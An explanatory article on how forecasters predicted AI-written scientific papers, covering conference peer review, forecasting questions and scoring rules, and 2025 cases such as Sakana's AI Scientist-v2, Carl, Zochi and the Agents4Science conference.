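# How well have forecasters predicted AI milestones in scientific publishing?

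## What exactly is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasts about AI in scientific publishing give a date or a probability for events such as the first AI-written paper in a peer-reviewed conference or journal. Since at least 2022, people have made them on public forecasting platforms, in prediction markets (where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens) and in surveys. Judging these forecasts requires defining the event, because "an AI published a paper" can describe at least four different events. Conference organisers can also rule some of these events out by policy. A probability is harder to call right or wrong than a yes-or-no prediction, because a 63% chance is compatible with either outcome.

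### How a paper gets in

In peer review, researchers check other researchers' work before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, conferences are generally more prestigious than journals, and the top three are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has one main round of submissions a year.

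ICML's 2026 timetable for reviewers is a representative example. Authors had until 28 January to submit. Reviewers bid for papers in their own area and wrote their reviews between 12 February and 12 March. Authors then responded to the reviews in a discussion that ran until 7 April, and received decisions on 30 April. Reviewers grade soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The lowest score in favor of acceptance is 4, a "weak accept", which is for a technically solid paper that others will probably build on despite some weaknesses. Reviewers do not see who the authors are. NeurIPS (2026) warns in its handbook for authors and reviewers that it will reject papers that break anonymity, so a reviewer would not ordinarily know whether a person or a machine had written the text.

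An area chair, a researcher in charge of a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a "meta-review" that recommends acceptance or rejection, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome. ICML requires at least three good-quality reviews for each paper and tells area chairs to go by their content, not just the average score. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that the area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program". Reviewers can also change their minds, and ICLR encourages area chairs to meet them to discuss borderline papers before making a final recommendation.

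So the "acceptance threshold" is less exact than it sounds. In ICLR reviews put online by Pangram, which makes AI-text detectors, a rating of 6 means "marginally above the acceptance threshold". But Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, an outside tally of the conference's review data, shows average scores from 2.5 to 8.5 for accepted papers and from 1 to 7 for rejected ones, so a paper averaging 5 could be accepted or rejected.

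An acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. In a retrospective on its review process, ICLR (2026) reported 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions, a rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew about 5,000 of those submissions, and the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking the rules (a "desk rejection"). Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted. A forecaster who wants a starting probability for an AI-generated submission has to choose between those figures. Some of the desk rejections are directly relevant to AI-written work, because the organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a reference to a non-existent publication, a widespread problem that they traced to the use of language models.

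Workshops, the smaller events held alongside these conferences, have a lower bar for acceptance. Their papers usually present preliminary findings. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), by Sakana AI, a company that builds a paper-writing system, reports that workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. Many workshops are also "non-archival", meaning that their papers do not count as published and can still be submitted to a main conference.

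Unlike conferences, most journals have no yearly deadline. An editor may reject a manuscript without sending it to referees. If it is reviewed, a favorable first decision is usually a request for revisions, which can take several rounds and many months. Acceptance standards also depend on the readership. ICML wants its area chairs to accept sound, new, well-written papers that are useful to at least some fraction of its community, while the editors of a leading general science journal want results that matter well outside one field. A forecast that an AI-generated paper will "pass peer review" could refer to any of these hurdles.

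### Four milestones under one name

The weakest claim is that an AI-generated paper (one whose idea, experiments and text come from an AI system) is good enough for some venue. One can test this without publishing the paper. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three such papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' consent, and one received an average reviewer score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The company's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

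Actual acceptance requires a decision by the venue. It is unclear whether the Sakana paper would have been accepted, because the organisers wrote no meta-review. Both sides had agreed in advance to withdraw the paper whatever its scores, and the company concedes that a meta-reviewer could in theory have rejected it. A venue can also accept an AI-generated paper without knowing it. When NeurIPS (2026) ran Pangram's detector on submissions to its position paper track, 273 of 969 got the top score, which indicates substantial AI use in many parts of the text. The same detector had flagged only 1% of accepted papers at ICLR 2026. Neither figure shows who had the idea or ran the experiments, and a paper generated from start to finish could have been accepted under human names. In practice, "the first accepted AI-generated paper" therefore means the first that someone disclosed. ICLR's *Policy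 on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires authors to include a section on how they used AI, which should make such cases easier to spot if authors comply.

Formal publication comes after acceptance. At NeurIPS, the authors upload a final version with a funding statement, and at least one of them must register and present the work in person. The organisers may revoke the paper's acceptance if nobody attends. Sakana's paper did not reach this stage, although its announcement has "Publication" in the title.

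A listed AI author is an AI system named on a paper's author line, alongside or instead of people. Whether a system is listed has little to do with how well it writes. NeurIPS says that "agents and LLMs cannot be authors" because authors take responsibility for the content. A forecast about a listed AI author at NeurIPS is therefore mostly a forecast about whether the organisers will change that rule or fail to enforce it.

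A text's listed author may not be its writer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, state that three language models did the primary drafting while people directed, checked and revised it, but the cover lists four people and no models. Somebody could also write a paper unaided and put a chatbot's name on it as a provocation.

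### A probability by a deadline, or a spread of dates

A binary forecast gives one probability that an event will happen before a deadline. The resolution criteria are the written rules that define the event and decide the outcome. They are unusually short for Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025* (2025), a contract on an American exchange for trading on events. The contract would pay out on Yes if NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR published a paper before 1 January 2026 that "lists an AI as an author". Preprints (manuscripts posted online before review) did not count, and the conferences were the source for settling the contract. The outcome was No. Under these rules, even a brilliant paper by an AI system would not have counted if it listed only human authors, while the human-written provocation above would have resolved the contract to Yes.

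Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people post probabilities and earn scores, has a nearly identical question with a later deadline. *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers the same three conferences and closes at the end of 2027. In June 2026, its community forecast was 63%, with 118 forecasters. The conference calendar makes the effective submission deadline earlier. ICLR took full papers for its 2026 meeting in September 2025, so on the same timetable a paper submitted there in September 2027 would be published too late to count.

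The other kind of forecast spreads probability over possible dates. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) concerns the top 50 scientific journals in the Scimago rankings, which order journals by their citations. By June 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 12 November 2027 from 23 forecasters, with the middle half of the probability between 1 August 2026 and 12 May 2030. This forecast gives the event an even chance of happening by the median date and a one-in-four chance of happening after 12 May 2030, so the median is not a prediction that it will happen in November 2027.

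Wording matters here as well. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* depends on the author line of papers in one journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, although it sounds like much the same question. In January 2025, its 29 forecasters had a median of May 2030 and put a 9.3% probability on a date after 2099.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. But if three in ten questions of a certain type resolve Yes, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by answering 30% every time, without identifying which ones will resolve Yes. Forecasters therefore also score better when they give higher probabilities to the questions that resolve Yes than to those that resolve No.

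The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. For the 63% forecast above, if a qualifying paper appears in time, the gap is 0.37 and the squared error is 0.137. If none appears, the gap is 0.63 and the squared error is 0.397. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way.

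The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so a higher score is better.

| Stated probability | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 63% | 0.137 | 0.397 | −0.46 | −0.99 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
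| 99% | 0.000 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Squared error and the log score differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A squared error cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9%, which raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not. Metaculus limits these penalties by accepting only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

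Both are "proper" scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. A simpler rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, lacks this property. Metaculus calculates that, for rolling a six on a fair die, the honest forecast of 17% would earn 0.72 on average under this rule, while a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

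For the Brier score the proof takes one line of algebra. If the event really has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. The second doesn't depend on the forecast, and it is larger for more uncertain events. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. A Brier score of 0.15 could therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so comparing groups that answered different questions can be misleading. Metaculus addresses this with a "Peer score", based on the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question.

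A forecast made the day before a deadline is usually much easier than one made two years out. Metaculus averages each person's score over the life of the question, so a probability that stands for a month counts about thirty times as much as one that stands for a day.

### Why one result says so little

A single outcome is not enough to tell a well-judged forecast from an overconfident one. If the right probability is 63%, an overconfident forecaster who says 90% will still score better than one who says 63% whenever the event happens, which is 63% of the time.

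Luck averages out slowly as the number of questions grows. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 63% to each of ten independent events, the share that comes true will typically differ from 63% by about 15 percentage points (one standard deviation). With a hundred events, the typical difference is about 5 points. It takes about 55 questions, all forecast at 63%, for the gap between 63% and a coin toss (50%) to equal two standard deviations, and about twice as many to detect that gap reliably.

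Those calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. A year of fast progress affects most of their outcomes at once. The problem is worse for questions about AI authorship, because a policy change at one conference could resolve both the Kalshi-type contract and the Metaculus question to Yes on the same day. Ten such questions may provide little more information than one. Resolved forecasts are scarce across the field. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work) "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration".

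### Checking a spread of dates or values

When a forecast is a whole probability distribution, the basic check is to find where the actual outcome fell in it. If the forecaster gave a 30% chance that the event would happen by the date it did, the outcome's position is 0.30. A single position can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half between 0.25 and 0.75.

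If the positions cluster near 0 and 1 instead of spreading evenly, the distributions were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident; if they cluster around the middle, the distributions were too wide. On date questions, a cluster near 0 means that events repeatedly happened earlier than expected. Small samples can mislead here too, because an uneven spread may be due to chance. With 20 questions, one expects 5 positions in each quarter of the range, but 8 in one quarter would not be unusual.

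Tamay (2019), a Metaculus user, asked how many AI papers would appear on the preprint server arXiv in 2019. The community's figure was 27,400 and the result was 27,050, a miss of about 1%. That is a good central estimate, but whether it is also well calibrated depends on the width of the range around it. If a forecaster had put the middle half of the probability between 27,300 and 27,500, the result would be far out in the tail. A middle half of 20,000 to 35,000 would put the result close to the centre, and the forecast's only fault would be vagueness.

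Forecasts given as probability distributions can also be scored. Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecast curve at the true value, so a narrow curve scores well if it is in the right place and badly if it is not. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score by treating the distribution as a stack of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible value, and adding up their squared errors.

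Treating a date forecast as such a stack also lets us score part of it before the event happens, because each date that passes settles one layer. In August 2025 the Metaculus forecast on the top-50 journals gave a 25% chance of an AI-written paper by 21 December 2025, 50% by September 2028 and 75% by June 2033. The question was still open in June 2026, so the 25% forecast has a squared error of 0.0625, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and worse than the 0.01 for a forecast of 10%. The probabilities for 2028 and 2033 can't be scored yet.

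The delay is evidence for a later date. If forecasters had learned only that the paper had not appeared by 21 December, they would have removed the first quarter of the distribution and rescaled the rest, and the median would have moved to between September 2028 and June 2033. It moved to November 2027 instead, so something else must have outweighed the delay.

Scoring only the questions that have closed biases the results. A date question closes when its event happens, so the first to close are those whose events came early. On that subset, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to have predicted events too late. Deadline questions are lopsided in the same way: the 63% question can resolve Yes on any day before 2028, but No only once 2028 begins. Metaculus allows for this by counting the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero in the average. Otherwise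 forecasters could raise their score by starting near 100%, while only a Yes is possible, and dropping towards the end. Anyone who tallies AI forecasts by hand has to make a similar correction, for instance by scoring every question, open or closed, on what its forecast gave for a single cut-off date.

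## Which AI-generated papers have passed peer review?

In 2025, three companies each announced that a paper by their AI system had passed peer review. Sakana AI and the Autoscience Institute had submitted to ICLR workshops, and Intology to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for language processing research. That October, an experimental online conference accepted 48 papers that each listed an AI system as first author. People helped in every case, some by choosing among finished manuscripts and others by writing parts of the text, so the date of the "first" AI-generated paper depends on how much human help is allowed. Sakana's workshop experiment is the best place to start because the researchers published the paper, two of its reviews and their own list of its faults.

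### How The AI Scientist-v2 produces a paper

The AI Scientist-v2 is a program that turns a broad topic into a finished manuscript by prompting several language models and running the code they write (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). For the ICLR experiment, the researchers gave it the theme of the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on negative results and unexpected findings in deep learning. The system proposed about twenty ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, and could search a database of scientific papers to see whether anyone had already tried them. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for applications in fields such as finance and agriculture, and got about twenty more.

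The experiments run in four stages. The system first gets a minimal version of the experiment to work, then tunes its settings, then carries out the main research plan, and finally changes or removes parts of the method to see which matter. Within each stage, it searches a branching tree of attempts. For each attempt, a language model writes a plan and code, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the attempt as faulty. Otherwise, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the plots. An attempt with unclear or misleading plots also counts as faulty. The system then picks several attempts to build on at once, debugging the faulty ones and trying to improve the others. When a stage ends, a language model chooses the best attempt as the starting point for the next stage.

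The previous version of The AI Scientist made changes one at a time, each building on the last, and Yamada and colleagues found that its experiments were often short-sighted. It also needed a person to write starting code for every new topic, whereas the second version writes its own.

Once the experiments are done, the system drafts the whole manuscript in one pass and then revises it. The image-reading model compares each figure with its caption and the text that refers to it. The system also receives the document's length and the page limit (four pages for this workshop), so nobody has to cut the text by hand.

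### Who chose the three submissions

Yamada and colleagues picked three of about forty ideas, based on how well each fitted the workshop and how interesting it looked. The system produced several complete manuscripts for each idea, starting from a different random point each time, and the researchers submitted the best one for each. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They say nobody edited the code, results, figures or text.

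The team's descriptions of how it chose the three papers differ slightly. Yamada and colleagues mention the manuscripts' coherence and scientific quality. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a later article by the same team (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), lists fit with the topic, correct formatting, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Checking the code against the idea takes scientific judgement, so people contributed more than the phrase "picked three papers" suggests.

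Lu and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, since the same three papers would otherwise have existed alongside many others. The filtering didn't change the papers' contents, but without it somebody would still have had to find the good ones. If the team had submitted everything, the reviewers would have had to do that work. A system that produced a good enough manuscript one time in twenty could still get a paper through this way, as long as the people running it could recognise the good one.

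Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, and they leave its success rate for future work. Their study is useful for checking a forecast about the first AI-generated paper to pass review, since one success is enough, but much less useful for forecasts of how many will follow.

### What the reviewers knew and what they missed

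The workshop received 43 submissions, including the system's three. Its organisers told reviewers that some papers might be AI-generated, without saying which, and let them opt out of reviewing such papers. Yamada and colleagues write in one place that reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review, but elsewhere in the same report that they knew in advance. Both Sakana AI and Lu and colleagues also say that reviewers knew in advance.

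One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of acceptance. Lu and colleagues report that the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of the three papers had independently had a 70% chance, one or none would have been accepted about 22% of the time. One success in three is below the workshop's average, but three papers are too few to show that the system was worse than average.

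The successful paper is about helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system proposed a penalty that discourages a network from changing its internal representation too much between successive steps of a sequence. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse. The paper therefore suited a workshop on negative results, but the choice of venue has drawn criticism. Sakana AI replies that it chose the workshop for its breadth of topics and that scientists need somewhere to publish ideas that fail. This is a fair defence of the paper's value, but the venue still makes the result harder to generalise, because a system that often fails to improve on existing methods can get a paper accepted more easily where negative results are welcome.

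Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One recommended acceptance with a score of 7 and was fairly confident. The other gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, a rating meaning that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should work and for tests on other kinds of networks and tasks.

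The team's inspection found more serious problems. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the network may already have seen many of the problems meant to test it. The manuscript also gave the impression that the penalty applied to the network's "hidden states" (its running memory of the sequence), when the code applied it to the numerical representations of the inputs. The more confident reviewer's summary contains this misunderstanding. One caption misinterpreted a graph, and the text credited a standard type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

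Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. That verdict is credible given the data overlap, especially since they had good reason to be generous to the system.

The team withdrew the paper as planned, because researchers had not yet settled whether such work belongs in the scientific record. The paper did not go through meta-review, but according to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. March 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for "good enough for a workshop", though the paper was neither formally accepted nor published.

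### A human-written article about the system

On 25 March 2026, Nature published an article by Lu and colleagues about The AI Scientist and the workshop experiment. Eight people wrote the article, so its publication does not show whether an AI-generated paper can get into a leading journal. Sakana AI (2026) correctly describes it as a paper about the work. ICLR lists *The AI Scientist-v2*, the researchers' report on their system, under the same workshop that reviewed the AI-generated papers. The withdrawn AI-generated paper is a different one, titled "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization".

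The journal received the article in July 2025 and accepted it in February 2026. Forecasters predicting when an AI-generated paper will appear in this kind of journal should allow for a similar delay after the work is finished.

The article contains new evidence on the trend. Lu and colleagues built an "Automated Reviewer", which combines five language-model reviews into a decision, and used it to grade papers that The AI Scientist had written with models of different ages. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and those from the recent models came close to borderline quality for a workshop.

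A pass from the Automated Reviewer is weak evidence that people would accept a paper. On ICLR papers from 2025, which it couldn't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that it would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject.) Human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment also reached 66%, but they made different mistakes. The Automated Reviewer would have accepted 52% of the rejected papers, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. It can still detect improvement if it is equally lenient towards every model.

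Sakana AI predicted in 2025 that systems like its own would write papers worthy of top conferences and journals. It gave no date, so nobody can score the prediction.

### Carl and the dispute over who was first

Autoscience, a start-up, announced its system Carl on 3 March 2025, shortly before Sakana's announcement. AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) reported that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted Carl's work. After covering Sakana's paper, R&D World (2025) added an editor's note on 17 March about Autoscience's earlier claim and said it was investigating both.

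Autoscience submitted four papers and got three accepted after anonymous review. Undark (2026) reports the same numbers and adds that the papers had "varying levels of human input". Sakana AI's announcement describes an unnamed group in the Tiny Papers track, almost certainly Autoscience. According to Sakana AI, people in that group wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited citations and formatting by hand. Sakana AI also claims that the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject, and that the papers got in because the track aims to be inclusive and has lower requirements than most ICLR workshops.

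Sakana AI is a competitor with an interest in making these papers look weak. But it attributes the details to the group's own technical report and published reviews, where others could check them, and the phrase "varying levels of human input" is consistent with its account.

In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, Buntz (2025) reports that Autoscience considers Carl's record better than Sakana's because Carl's papers went through meta-review and were reviewed outside a niche venue for negative results. Autoscience also points out that three of Carl's four papers were accepted, compared with one of Sakana's three. The meta-review is a real difference, since Sakana's paper never had one. The difference in acceptance rates means very little. If all seven papers had been equally likely to succeed and four of them did, Carl would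 have had at least three of the successes 37% of the time by chance. The two companies also faced different standards, and Autoscience presumably chose which papers to submit, because its founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read.

By late April, Autoscience had reported another acceptance, this time for a full-length paper in an ICLR workshop track. An improved version of Carl had developed an idea from the earlier submissions. Carl tested whether a language model's early internal activity predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and reported 93.1% accuracy. The company says people made only minor edits to citations and formatting.

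If that is accurate, the full-length paper is a better candidate for the first accepted AI-generated workshop paper than either of the March claims. Sakana's paper had no human editing, but it did not receive a final decision. The Tiny Papers did, but humans seem to have written a fair amount of the text. Which paper counts as first changes the date by less than two months. That difference is small for a forecast made years ahead, but it could decide a question with a deadline at the end of March.

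### Zochi at a main conference

In *Zochi publishes a paper*, Intology announced that ACL's main conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi on weaknesses in the safeguards of language models. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%. It accepted another 1,392 as "Findings", a separate category, so a forecasting question that counted any acceptance at ACL would have been much easier to satisfy. According to Intology, Zochi's paper received a meta-review score of 4, which put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

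Intology says that people supplied only a general research area. Zochi then found a specific direction in the literature, devised a method, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. An ICLR workshop had already accepted an earlier version, and Zochi improved the method and ran more thorough experiments for ACL. Intology submitted only this paper to ACL, so there is no acceptance rate to calculate.

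People made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed small writing errors. They also reviewed the paper internally several times and checked all the results and code before submitting it. They wrote the response to the peer reviews without using Zochi.

I think most readers would accept human help with figures and formatting as minor, but the response to reviewers is harder to dismiss, because a good one can get a borderline paper accepted. With a score as high as Intology reports, the paper might well have been accepted anyway. Still, human authors defended the AI-generated paper to ACL's reviewers, so Intology's statement that Zochi "independently" passed peer review goes too far.

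Zochi's paper may still count as AI-generated despite the internal checks, because a supervisor who verifies a student's results doesn't become the author of the work. But the checks could have caught the kind of error that Sakana's team found in its own submission, so the paper's acceptance doesn't show how reliable Zochi is when nobody checks its work.

The number of papers ACL accepted confirms how selective the conference was, but Intology is the only source for the claim that Zochi did the work, and it was preparing to sell access to Zochi at the time. The company listed people as the authors and recommends crediting AI systems in the acknowledgements, so the paper would not satisfy a forecast that an AI would be listed as an author.

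On a moderately generous definition, an AI-generated paper reached a main conference in 2025, the same year as the workshop papers. A stricter definition that excludes human help with the figures or the response to reviewers would rule out Zochi's paper. The outcome is ambiguous for forecasts that didn't specify how much human help was allowed.

### A conference for AI authors

Contrary to the usual rules, Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required the main author of each paper to be an AI system, though people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, who include the conference's organisers, report 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete, in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the 253 complete submissions. *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (Science News,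 2025) gives the number of total submissions as 314.

That is close to ACL's acceptance rate, but the review was very different. Three language models scored all 253 complete papers from 1 to 6, using NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines. Only the 79 with an average of at least 4 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review in their final decision.

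The AI reviewers' scores differed considerably, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the length of the scale. Gemini's review called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper reported only the favorable results. Acceptance at Agents4Science depended partly on a first round of AI review, which ordinary conferences don't use.

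Authors had to estimate how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing AI had done. They reported that AI had done at least 95% of all four in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. About seven of the roughly 59 almost fully AI-generated submissions were accepted, a rate of 12%, compared with roughly 21% for the rest.

Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine if the two groups were equally good, and the estimates come from the authors themselves. Papers in which AI did more than half of every step made up almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%). So if human help made a difference, it seems to have been between papers with a little help and those with practically none.

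Only 16.7% of accepted papers used a specialised research system such as Carl or Zochi. Most used general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, so acceptance did not require a specialised system.

The quality of the submissions was mixed. In 142 of the 253 complete submissions, an automated check found at least one reference that it could not match to a real publication. Some of these may have been false alarms, but a single confirmed case would have been enough for rejection under ICLR's 2026 rule. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". Another reviewer, an economics professor, called a simulation of a job market "really interesting" and found its results well supported. Silvia Terragni, who worked on that study, said that ChatGPT had proposed the idea after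 she described the kinds of problems her company faces.

All 48 papers accepted by Agents4Science, a one-day conference, listed an AI model as first author. They are weak evidence for forecasts about established venues, because the organisers created the conference for AI-authored papers. Agents4Science lets authors submit the same papers elsewhere, and acceptance by an ordinary journal or conference would be separate, stronger evidence.

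### Why detected text doesn't add to the count

Of the 969 submissions to the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, 273 scored 100% on Pangram's detector, which might suggest that many more AI-generated papers have passed peer review without being disclosed.

A paper can score 100% and still contain some human writing. Pangram's detector splits a paper into stretches of about 250 to 350 words and flags each one that it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper scores 100% if the detector flags every stretch. When the organisers repeated the analysis with stretches of about 100 words, only 2.16% of submissions scored 100%. The others could still be fully AI-generated, because none of the ten papers that the organisers had generated with ChatGPT as a test scored 100% with the shorter stretches either.

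Much of the flagged text probably did come from AI. NeurIPS ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference with a similar style, held before ChatGPT came out, and none scored as high as 50%. In the position paper track itself, the share of papers scoring 100% more than tripled in a year, from 8.2% in 2025. The track required people to write their papers substantially themselves. Its chairs decided to reject 178 submissions for breaking that rule and to request evidence of compliance for another 123.

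But the detector examines only the wording. In one of the organisers' tests, it flagged a passage that a model had written from a person's one-sentence thesis. A researcher who spent months developing an argument and then asked a chatbot to write it up could get the same score as someone who asked for a paper on any topic. Many position papers have no experiments to attribute to anyone, because they consist mainly of argument.

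The flagged papers were also only submissions, so a high score doesn't show that any of them passed peer review.

The table compares the disclosed cases from 2025. Descriptions of human help come from the developers or authors unless it says otherwise.

| Date | System | Venue | Bar | Human role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The AI Scientist-v2 | ICLR workshop on negative results | 70% acceptance rate | Set the theme, chose the ideas and the best manuscripts; no editing | One of three papers scored above the threshold; withdrawn with no formal decision |
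| March 2025 | Carl | ICLR workshops, Tiny Papers track | Lower than most ICLR workshops, according to a competitor | Wrote related work, polished language and edited citations, according to a competitor | Three of four papers accepted |
| April 2025 | Carl, improved version | ICLR workshop track, full-length paper | Workshop level | Minor edits to citations and formatting | Accepted |
| 2025 | Zochi | ACL main conference | About 20% acceptance rate | Chose the research area, made figures, fixed errors, checked results, answered reviewers | Accepted, according to Intology, with people as authors |
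| October 2025 | Various, mostly general-purpose models | Agents4Science | 19% of complete submissions, with AI reviewers in the first round | From almost none to substantial | 48 papers accepted, each with an AI as first author |

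## What did forecasting crowds say about AI-authored papers, and how did the questions turn out?

By June 2026, the three main Metaculus questions on AI papers were still open, although AI-generated papers had passed review at an ICLR workshop and at ACL's main conference in 2025. Those papers didn't count because the questions require either a paper in a highly ranked journal or an AI listed as an author at particular venues. Two markets on whether an AI would be listed as an author reached their deadlines at the end of 2025. One resolved to No, and the other almost certainly did too. These results are too few to judge how accurate the forecasters were. But the forecasts changed considerably between early 2025 and mid-2026, as forecasters became more optimistic about AI papers on some questions and less optimistic on one.

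### A paper in a leading journal

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus opened its question on the top 50 journals, and it can leave the question open until 2050. The paper must be "AI-written", but its listed authors may be people. In January 2025, the median forecast from 22 forecasters was 29 June 2029, with the middle half of the probability between March 2026 and June 2034. By August the median was September 2028. It had hardly moved by November, when the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article* (2024) showed it as 6 September 2028. By June 2026 it was about ten months earlier, in November 2027.

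Over those 17 months, the median forecast went from about four and a half years away to less than a year and a half away. Forecasters also came to see a long delay as less likely. In November 2025 they gave a one-in-four chance that the event would come after June 2033, but by June 2026 they gave the same chance that it would come after May 2030.

Nature's article on The AI Scientist came out in March 2026, between the November and June forecasts. People wrote that article, so it did not settle the question, but it may have persuaded some forecasters that a leading journal was interested in such work. Metaculus counted 23 forecasters in August 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, so apparently nobody new had joined, and a few people revising old forecasts could have produced the whole shift in the median.

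The January 2025 forecast implied a 25% chance of a qualifying paper by 20 March 2026. None had appeared by then, so this part of the forecast has a squared error of 0.0625, the same as the August forecast's error for its December date. Nearly the same people made both forecasts about the same event, so the two results amount to one mild success.

The question on the *Annals of Mathematics* requires a computer program to be listed as an author. Its median forecast has moved earlier at a similar pace, from 3 May 2030 in January 2025 to 6 November 2029 in August and 27 December 2028 in June 2026, when 32 people had taken part. In the January 2025 forecast, as Metaculus displayed it, a quarter of the probability fell before 22 July 2025, about six months away, and almost a tenth fell after 2099. Some forecasters probably thought the event was imminent and others that it would never happen, in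 which case the median described neither group. No such paper had appeared by the July date.

A larger crowd has forecast whether AI will be able to do the mathematics, regardless of who is credited as the author. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) is a market on Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with play money. It is based on a bet between Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. The market resolves yes if, by March 2030, AI can repeatedly write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. A single unaided proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would also be enough. Litt judges the outcome and intends to favor Besiroglu if it is unclear. In April 2026 the market had 293 traders and its price implied a 63%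 chance of yes.

This fits badly with the Metaculus forecast. Suppose the *Annals* would list an AI as an author only after it reached Besiroglu's standard. If an AI has a 63% chance of reaching that standard by March 2030 and a 50% chance of being listed by December 2028, then a listing would have to follow the ability at least 79% of the time, and quickly. That looks much too high, since publishers generally refuse to list AI systems as authors. Mathematicians could credit a program for a smaller contribution, and the two sites have different users, which might explain some of the mismatch. Many Metaculus forecasters may also have been thinking about mathematical ability and paid little attention to whether the AI would be listed as an author.

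### The conferences' rules on authorship

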